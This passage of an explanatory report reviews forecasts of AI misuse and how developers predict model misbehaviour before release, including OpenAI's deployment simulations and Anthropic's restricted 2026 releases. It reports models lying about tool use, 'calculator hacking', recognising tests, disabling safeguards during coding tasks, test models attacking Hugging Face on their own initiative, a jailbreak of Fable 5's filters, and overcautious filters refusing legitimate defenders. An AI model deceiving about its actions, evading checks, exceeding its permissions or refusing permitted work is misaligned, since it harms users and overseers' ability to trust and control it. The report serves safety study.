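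Brundage and colleagues' list of scenarios also omitted a common abuse, creating sexual images of real people without their consent. It appears in 22 pairings, and sexual material involving children appears in another nine, for a total of 12 percent. Some people sold the images or offered to "undress" women in photographs for a fee, and others used them to bully girls at school. The victims were mostly private individuals or celebrities, whereas the forecasters had given much of their attention to threats against states, institutions and computer systems.

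The table shows how well the main predictions about influence operations match these records. The predictions about fake recordings and swing districts come from Brundage and colleagues, and the rest come from Goldstein and colleagues.

| Prediction | Recorded so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of people produce propaganda | Party staff, consultants and private citizens all used AI | Fulfilled, though nobody has a before-and-after count |
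| Firms for hire become more important | Isolated cases, such as the sheriff's consultants | Too little evidence |
| Campaigns grow and cost less | Small gains among networks that Meta investigated | Weakly fulfilled |
| New tactics, such as personal chatbots | AI telephone callers that discussed issues with voters | Happened, but rarely |
| Messages become more persuasive | Little or no visible effect on election results | Not shown |
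| Campaigns become harder to discover | Meta kept finding them through their behaviour | Not fulfilled on Meta's evidence, which excludes any it missed |
| Realistic fake recordings of leaders | Biden's voice, and a video of Vladimir Putin declaring martial law | Fulfilled |
| Personalised disinformation in swing districts | Two pairings of personal targeting with opinion manipulation, anywhere | Rare at most |

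Another reason the scores for Goldstein and colleagues are provisional is that they wrote only about text, whereas most of the tactics that Marchal and colleagues recorded involved images, audio or video.

### Hacking and fraud

Brundage and colleagues based their forecasts about digital crime on a trade-off between quantity and quality. Suppose a criminal can either send a million identical messages, which fool one recipient in 10,000, or write 1,000 personal ones, which fool one in 20. The first method produces 100 victims and the second 50. If software could write a million personal messages that worked just as well, there would be 50,000 victims. They also predicted that criminals would use AI to find software flaws faster and to automate routine tasks, such as corresponding with people whose files they had locked.

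When the report appeared in February 2018, its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey of people attending Black Hat, a large security conference, 62 percent thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. That forecast is nearly impossible to check, because investigators often can't tell after an attack whether AI, a person or a simple program carried it out.

Six years later, fraud was much better documented than hacking. Marchal and colleagues' data include 45 pairings for scams and fraud and three for cyberattacks. Nearly half of the fraud pairings involved impersonating a real person. In one case, criminals used AI to pose as several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and persuaded the worker to transfer $25 million. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pass as another person in a video chat. This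 was one of their better predictions, although people rather than a chatbot ran the scam.

The prediction that attackers would commonly exploit weaknesses in AI systems was less accurate. Apart from research demonstrations, Marchal and colleagues found only two cases in which people had compromised such systems. In one, they wanted to stop companies from collecting copyrighted work without permission, and in the other, they wanted to give users a chatbot without content restrictions. Other attacks may have gone unreported.

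By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. This evidence included AI companies' security analyses, which indicated that malicious actors and state-associated groups were using AI tools to assist their operations. Brundage and colleagues were right about the direction, but most of the public evidence arrived after their five-year period ended. Clark later saw the same timing problem in OpenAI's decision on GPT-2.

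"Assist" can mean anything from translating an email to doing most of the work of a break-in. The forecast about cost implies that there are more successful attacks, and evidence that attackers use AI does not establish such an increase. Even for scams and fraud, which have many documented cases, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Without such data, nobody can tell whether the number of victims has risen slightly or enormously.

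In the most dramatic hacking scenario in the 2018 report, criminals keep updating malicious software to exploit newly discovered flaws. The software locks the devices of tens of millions of people, who each pay €300 to recover them, at a total cost of at least €3 billion. Large companies have already used the same methods to protect themselves, and the victims are mostly people with older phones, laptops and household devices. Marchal and colleagues' collection contains nothing of this kind. The detail about older devices is still useful to developers because it suggests that people with the weakest protection may not benefit even if defenders get a new ability first.

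### How well people foresee harm

The forecasters of 2018 and 2023 were specialists with months to think. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, studied how well ordinary people notice possible failures. They wrote 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, many based on reported incidents, and assigned one to each of 960 Americans. About half read only how someone was using Waso and had to say what might go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong, and judged how likely it was.

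Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mostly named bad answers. About 28 percent of their responses mentioned poor output, and 27 percent mentioned invented facts. They rarely mentioned uses the developer had not anticipated or malicious use, even though malicious use is common in reported incidents. In one scenario about unanticipated use, which closely resembles the AI Dungeon affair, players share ways to make a game produce sexual stories about children.

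People who read about a failure generally thought it was likely to happen in real life, and they rated failures caused by the way people use a chatbot as especially likely. They could therefore recognise a kind of harm that participants seldom thought of unprompted. OpenAI was in a similar position before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, when staff knew about the danger but had no test for it. A developer will learn more about its blind spots by describing a situation to outsiders and asking what could happen next than by asking their opinion of a list of known harms.

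Concrete situations also helped people think about consequences. When Li and colleagues asked about AI in general, participants who mentioned risks tended to name broad social ones, such as job losses. The scenarios prompted a wider range, including financial loss and physical injury. For a given scenario, people tended to name the same consequences whether or not they had read about the failure. For example, if a cook uses Waso to find a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, people can see, without knowing the chatbot's answer, that the friend could get hurt.

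The survey measured awareness, not forecasting accuracy. A participant who named a different failure from the one in the original incident may have named an equally likely one. Most scenarios also asked participants to imagine being the user, and few people imagine themselves doing deliberate harm. The sample was unusual too, since 93 percent already used generative AI. Even the eight specialists who checked the scenarios had trouble with the category of unanticipated use. One pointed out that if Waso is a general-purpose model, it is hard to say when a use counts as unanticipated.

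Sceptics have made successful predictions as well. When Meta released LLaMA in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that it would not cause a flood of misinformation. They argued that propagandists have more trouble reaching an audience than producing material, and that a language model does little to help them reach one. The evidence from 2024 supports them, though they did part of the assessment themselves. Their reasoning also applies only to harms that need a large audience. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate can do damage with very few viewers, and a fraudster needs only one person to believe a voice on the telephone.

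### Gaps in the record

A company can count only the misuse it can see. Clegg reports that several influence operations moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards than Meta's. Fake videos about the American election, which US intelligence agencies linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram instead of Facebook. If a ban only drives a propagandist to another platform, the company will record a success while the total amount of propaganda stays the same. The same happens when a banned customer of a hosted model switches to an open one.

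Machine-written text is especially easy to miss. A fact-checker who disproves a written rumour usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, whereas a faked photograph may contain visible errors. Meta's figure of less than 1 percent is therefore probably too low for text, the only medium Goldstein and colleagues made predictions about.

News reports have a different bias. Journalists are more likely to write about an AI imitation of a president than about a pensioner who lost her savings to a scam, so Marchal and colleagues may have overestimated political manipulation relative to private fraud. They also acknowledge that covert operations may go unreported. Like OpenAI's search of online forums for misuse of GPT-2, news reports are most likely to reveal people who take the least care to hide.

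Safeguards also complicate the comparison, because they may have prevented some of the predicted harm. In the month before the American election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading politicians. Many of the users probably wanted a joke or were testing the limits. But if 1 percent of the requests had led to a deceptive post, there would have been 5,900 more deceptive posts, compared with 78 AI cases of any kind in WIRED's worldwide database.

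Refusals probably don't explain most of the shortfall, however. A determined propagandist could have used another image generator or paid an editor a few hundred dollars. The large number of cheap fakes suggests that people who wanted to deceive voters had no trouble doing so. Meta's refusals probably had more effect on casual users, who would not have paid an editor.

The same uncertainty is harder to resolve for biological weapons, because nobody can wait for many cases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. If no attack follows, the companies may have overestimated the danger, or the safeguards may have worked. Open models without comparable safeguards could serve as a comparison, but their developers would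 not know who had tried to use them to develop biological weapons, or how far they got.

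## Simulating a deployment before release: OpenAI's 2026 study

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often, in every 100,000 replies, a new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Unlike the forecasters of 2018 and 2023, they published numbers they could check. They made the forecasts by giving the new model real conversations that people had already had with an older one.

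OpenAI's usual tests include many difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models answered badly. These prompts are useful for checking whether a model has improved at its known weak points, but poor for estimating how often ordinary users will get a bad answer, because ordinary users seldom write such prompts. Williams and colleagues add that hand-made tests cover only the failures somebody thought of, and that models often recognise them as tests.

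### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps.

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. A second model, acting as a grader, counts each kind of misbehaviour on the updated list. The researchers freeze the grader's instructions, and the rates become the forecast.
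5. After release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

Suppose a user asked an earlier model for hotel prices in Lisbon, received a list, and then asked whether the model had looked them up. The new model receives the conversation up to and including that question. If it says it checked a website when it did not, the grader records a lie about tools.

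The new model therefore adds only one reply to a conversation that its predecessor partly wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. More than half were with GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background.

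Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the results, and some of these were made after the model's release. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers therefore could not have adjusted the second set to fit the results, but it came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release GPT-5.4.

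### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest useful forecast for a release decision is whether a problem will become more or less common. Across three releases, OpenAI had results from its difficult prompts for 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54 percent).

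The difficult prompts failed to predict the direction of a change in six cases, three of which concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change there. Without those three cases, the simulation got the direction right in nine cases out of ten and the prompts in seven out of ten. The simulation detected extremist content in only one or two replies per 100,000, so it may have got the direction right partly by luck.

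The forecast rates were also close to the real ones. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15.

A high correlation is easier to achieve than it sounds. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always hundreds of times more common than others, so the previous model's rates are enough to predict most of the pattern. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories and less accurate for nine, with no overall gain.

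| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

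The simulation's most impressive prediction, in the first row, was that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which it did. But the simulation also predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often. GPT-5.4 actually did so two and a half times as often, so a developer worried about dependent users would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The overall result depends heavily on how the researchers scored the forecasts. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability *p*, and the behaviour appears in *K* of *N* replies, the penalty is

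−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

A forecaster receives a large penalty for calling a behaviour very unlikely when it happens often. Common behaviours can also affect the average far more than rare ones. Excluding invented facts, the most common behaviour, from the total would have given the simulation the better score.

When the researchers registered their forecasts in that same category, they mistakenly copied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. They found the error after seeing the outcomes and corrected it, although the correction counted against their own method.

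They also point out that the simulation beat the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed a lot, and a developer cannot know in advance which those will be. Still, a warning about a large increase is more useful to someone deciding on a release than a slightly better estimate of a stable rate.

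### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The least accurate forecast was for a behavior that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

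To find out why the forecasts went wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users were the same, so any gap between the simulated rates and those OpenAI had already measured in ChatGPT had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors, including this one. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was research software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT, a problem it has since fixed.

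This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict how users will change. But the real rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than they did between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted the system prompt and other settings. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations might help.

The simulation was better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. When the team simulated the release of GPT-5.1 after the fact, the automated search found the behavior, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases, and it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence of how well the search would find rarer problems.

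OpenAI had begun to publish such forecasts before it finished the study. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, said the method was experimental and had sometimes significant biases. By July the simulation had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that it reproduced GPT-5.5's actual rates with a median error of 1.2. That figure measures how realistic the simulation was, not how well it forecast a new model. The card also says that OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software too much in the meantime, so it skipped the fifth step, which distinguishes this method from an ordinary test.

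### Tests that look like real use

The method also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, an advantage that does not depend on exact rates. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from tests or real use. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of simulated ones and almost all of the traditional tests.

Coding agents are harder to simulate, because they may run hundreds of commands that read or change files and contact other services. An unreleased model with access to the real systems could do the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore used another model to imitate the systems' responses. It gave this model the record of what had originally happened, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier responses and read-only access to some services. A judge was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked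 to pick the real one. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated record 50 percent of the time. It did so 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had none of this help, and 49.5 percent when the model had all of it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a safeguard to get a task done, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original records, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model expressed such awareness. That makes the improvement more believable, although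 a model may notice a test without writing it down.

### WildChat as a substitute for private conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its users' conversations. To find out whether outsiders could do something similar, the researchers repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public dataset of volunteers' chats. These conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with much older models.

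Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate but still useful. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates. They report that 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean anywhere from about one case to 110. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking did appear in the WildChat test, at about the rate seen in ChatGPT, even though no model did this when the volunteers were chatting.

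Errors were largest for six categories connected with agents and tools, at about 37 times those for the rest. WildChat is of little use for these categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

WildChat also allows comparisons between companies, which do not share their private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes situations to provoke bad behaviour, and the two rankings of those models almost matched. Perhaps models that fail in ordinary chats also tend to fail when the stakes are high. Or perhaps Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failings, in which case the agreement is no evidence about rare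 and serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models.

### One failure in ten million conversations

Even with perfect realism, a simulation can find only what occurs in its sample. Suppose a new model fails catastrophically once in every 10 million conversations, independently each time. The chance that a sample of *n* conversations contains no such failure is

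(1 − 1/10,000,000)^*n*.

| Conversations simulated | Chance of seeing no failure | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 million | 90% | 10% |
| 10 million | 37% | 63% |
| 30 million | 5% | 95% |

So a developer that simulated a million conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure. If its service handled 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day. The developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once before release, more than 20 times as many as OpenAI analysed in the whole study.

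OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. An unknown kind of misbehaviour had to be more common to be discovered. The researchers assumed that their search would notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, so they could rule out only new behaviours more common than roughly one in 35,000.

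A larger sample would also require a more accurate grader. Thirty million replies would contain about three real failures, but a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000 would add 300 false alarms. People could read all the flagged replies, so the greater danger is that the grader misses all three failures. A developer would have trouble checking for this because it would have few or no examples of such a rare failure to test the grader on.

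A failure's rate can be estimated from fewer samples by making the failure more common and then correcting for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for a single request. It alters the model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more readily, then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the original was 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated rate for the original is 0.1 divided by 100,000, or one in a million, and obtaining it takes far fewer attempts than direct sampling would.

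This can reveal that a particular request is more dangerous than it looks, but only if the developer already has the request.

### Extrapolating from small tests to large deployments

Jones and colleagues extrapolate to requests the developer has not tried. A test provides information about risk even when every answer was harmless, because one request might have had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and another a one in a billion chance.

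Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. In a deployment with *n* requests, this is roughly the probability for the most dangerous one. The method converts it to a score, *ψ*(*n*) = −log(−log *Q*(*n*)). The theory of extreme values, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, suggests that for the most dangerous requests

log(1/*n*) = *aψ*(*n*) + *b*.

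The researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. Rearranging gives the forecast for any larger number of requests:

*ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))).

This means −log *Q* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests and gets the first two rows of this invented example.

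| Number of requests, *n* | Elicitation probability of the worst, *Q*(*n*) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Here −log *Q* falls by a third at each step. The developer would probably have seen no harmful answer if it had asked each of the 1,000 questions once. Yet the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

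Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could make forecasts from a small part of them and check against a larger part. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Some of the others missed by far more, which brought the average error to 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50.

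A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of about 250. It underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. But real instructions can take many forms. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers generated hundreds of answers to each request and checked whether they contained a key ingredient or step. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

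The method needs test requests that are typical of real ones, and it assumes that users do not adapt by rewording requests that nearly worked. It also requires the ten highest scores to already follow the straight line, although a different random sample could give a noticeably different slope. The researchers expect the line to continue to billions of requests, which is six powers of ten beyond a test of 1,000, but they never checked a forecast over more than three powers of ten.

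Replayed conversations could supply more realistic requests than a model would invent. OpenAI would then have to generate many replies to each request instead of one, which would take many times more compute. It could reduce this by concentrating on the requests that seemed most dangerous after the first few replies, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

### A new model with the old users

Deployment simulation forecasts how a new model would behave with the old model's users. This approximates real use well when the new model is a modest update. The error from using GPT-5.2's conversations to represent GPT-5.4's was fairly small, so people had not changed their habits much. But the researchers measured real use only from one to three weeks after release, and people keep finding new uses for months.

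As an invented example, suppose users ask for help with a certain crime in one conversation in 1,000, and the new model wrongly helps in 2 percent of those conversations. The simulation would correctly forecast two failures per 100,000 conversations. If word spreads that the new model is good at this, and users start to ask for it in five conversations in 1,000, there will be ten failures per 100,000, five times the forecast, even though the model still wrongly helps in only 2 percent of those conversations.

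New tools can also lead users to make new kinds of requests, as ChatGPT's improved image generator did in 2025. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

The sample also left out many of the people already using OpenAI's models. The ChatGPT forecasts excluded API customers, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A business that builds a game or a medical service on the API could therefore bring in a population that the forecasts did not cover. For technical reasons, the forecasts also excluded conversations with attachments, so a patient's question about an uploaded blood test would not be in the sample. The separate coding simulations used the work of OpenAI's own employees, who probably make different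 requests from its customers.

Finally, the graders see only what the model wrote, not what people did with it. Like OpenAI's usage categories, they can miss a fraudster's request that looks ordinary. They also can't tell whether someone who received bad advice about a medicine followed it or checked with a pharmacist first. Even a fault that is visible in the text can go undetected if nobody has defined it as a fault. Replaying conversations could have exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but sycophancy is not one of the 20 categories, so OpenAI would have had to rely on the open-ended search to notice it.

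OpenAI's researchers do not expect to find every failure before release. Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) argues that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, and proposes using people's reactions to find them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later example from limited internal use, in which a model trained to work on tasks for long periods failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model while it developed new tests.

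## Claude Mythos, GPT-5.6 and the restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI uses simulations to forecast how a new model will behave with the old model's users. A developer can also reduce its uncertainty about users by choosing them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave powerful new models first to people who protect software, because the models had become good at breaking into it. In June the US government began to take part in these decisions, and for two weeks it helped choose who could use OpenAI's newest model.

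### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not offer the model to the public. Its staff had been using an early version since February 24. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had not taken with any earlier model. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

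Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives this ability as the main reason for withholding the model. Defenders could use it to find and repair flaws, but attackers could use it to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the ability came with general programming skill, because a model that can understand and change complex software can also find weak points in it. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that general improvements to models could bring harmful abilities nobody had planned.

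Anthropic's formal safety rules did not require it to withhold the model. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company assessed four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developer's wishes, and AI that speeds up AI research. It judged that catastrophic risk remained low, and thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It restricted access because of a separate judgement about hacking.

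Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security. The 11 launch partners were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two chipmakers (Nvidia and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, the network equipment maker Cisco, Apple and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. They used the model through Anthropic's API or cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

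Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in credits. Divided equally among 50 organisations, that would be $2 million each, enough for 16 billion tokens if spent entirely on output. Anthropic also promised to donate $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

Anthropic said that by launch, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. This is good evidence of the model's ability, and OpenAI indirectly supported it in June by using Mythos Preview as a benchmark for its own model's hacking skills. The public benefit depends on how many of the flaws software makers fixed and how many people installed the fixes.

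### One model in two forms

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic launched one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. The two differed in the safeguards around the model.

Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. The classifiers also look for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

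| Version | Who could use it | Cybersecurity requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers most of them |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | The new model answers | Filters stay on |
| Planned version for biology | A small number of vetted researchers | Filters stay on | The new model answers |

Anthropic was now restricting tasks as well as people. A novelist and a bank could both use the new model for most things, but only a vetted organisation could use it to attack software. Restricting tasks wastes much less of a general-purpose model's value than withholding the whole model from the public. It also requires a classifier to detect a dangerous task from the text of a conversation, which is difficult when a defender and an attacker ask for the same thing.

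Anthropic's solution was to block more requests than it needed to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers stop clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for flaws. They also stop some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Someone who tricks a classifier slightly may then get an answer to a request within that margin without reaching anything dangerous.

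Tricking a model or its filters in this way is called jailbreaking. A universal jailbreak unlocks many kinds of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a single kind. Before the launch, outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

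The biology filter was broader than those on earlier models, which had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. One reason was a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had not specifically trained its models for this task, yet they did better than sophisticated models built for proteins. The company was no longer confident that it could list the dangerous questions in advance, so it redirected most biology questions.

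### The cost to legitimate users

According to Anthropic's early data, the filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This average doesn't show how often they intervened for people who work in a filtered field. Suppose biologists account for 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and the filters intervene in 18 of those and in 20 of the other 980. The overall rate would be 3.8 percent, but biologists would lose access to the new model in 90 percent of their sessions.

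Users whose requests are flagged still get an answer from Opus 4.8, which is better than a refusal. Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. Three days after the launch, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned that many users had complained that the filters were too broad. At the end of June, the company added a classifier that wrongly flagged still more requests during routine programming and debugging.

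Businesses also gave up some privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. It said it would use the data only for safety, such as detecting an attack spread over many requests, and acknowledged that the policy hurt its relations with customers.

Overcautious models can also hinder people responding to an attack. In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. A defender examining an intrusion has to discuss the attacker's methods in detail, and a filter can easily mistake that for an attack. In this case,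 the victim benefited from the open model's developer having no control over who used it.

### The June directive

President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualified. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could work with officials to choose those partners. An abandoned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

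The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government used its existing export control powers to restrict two models Anthropic had just released.

On June 12 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and, according to Fortune (2026), covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening and kept its other models available.

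The government had asked Anthropic to separate users by citizenship, but the company could not do so, even for Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Anthropic had vetted the organisations but did not know every employee who used the model.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also said that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

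This argument about marginal risk is persuasive for the flaws listed in Amazon's report. If a free model can find the same flaws, recalling Fable 5 does little to protect anyone from them. The argument is weaker against the fear that the same technique would work on harder targets, which weaker models could not attack. Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of Fable 5's unique abilities, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders have mainly Anthropic's account.

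Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, applying the same standard to every model would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. It still said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

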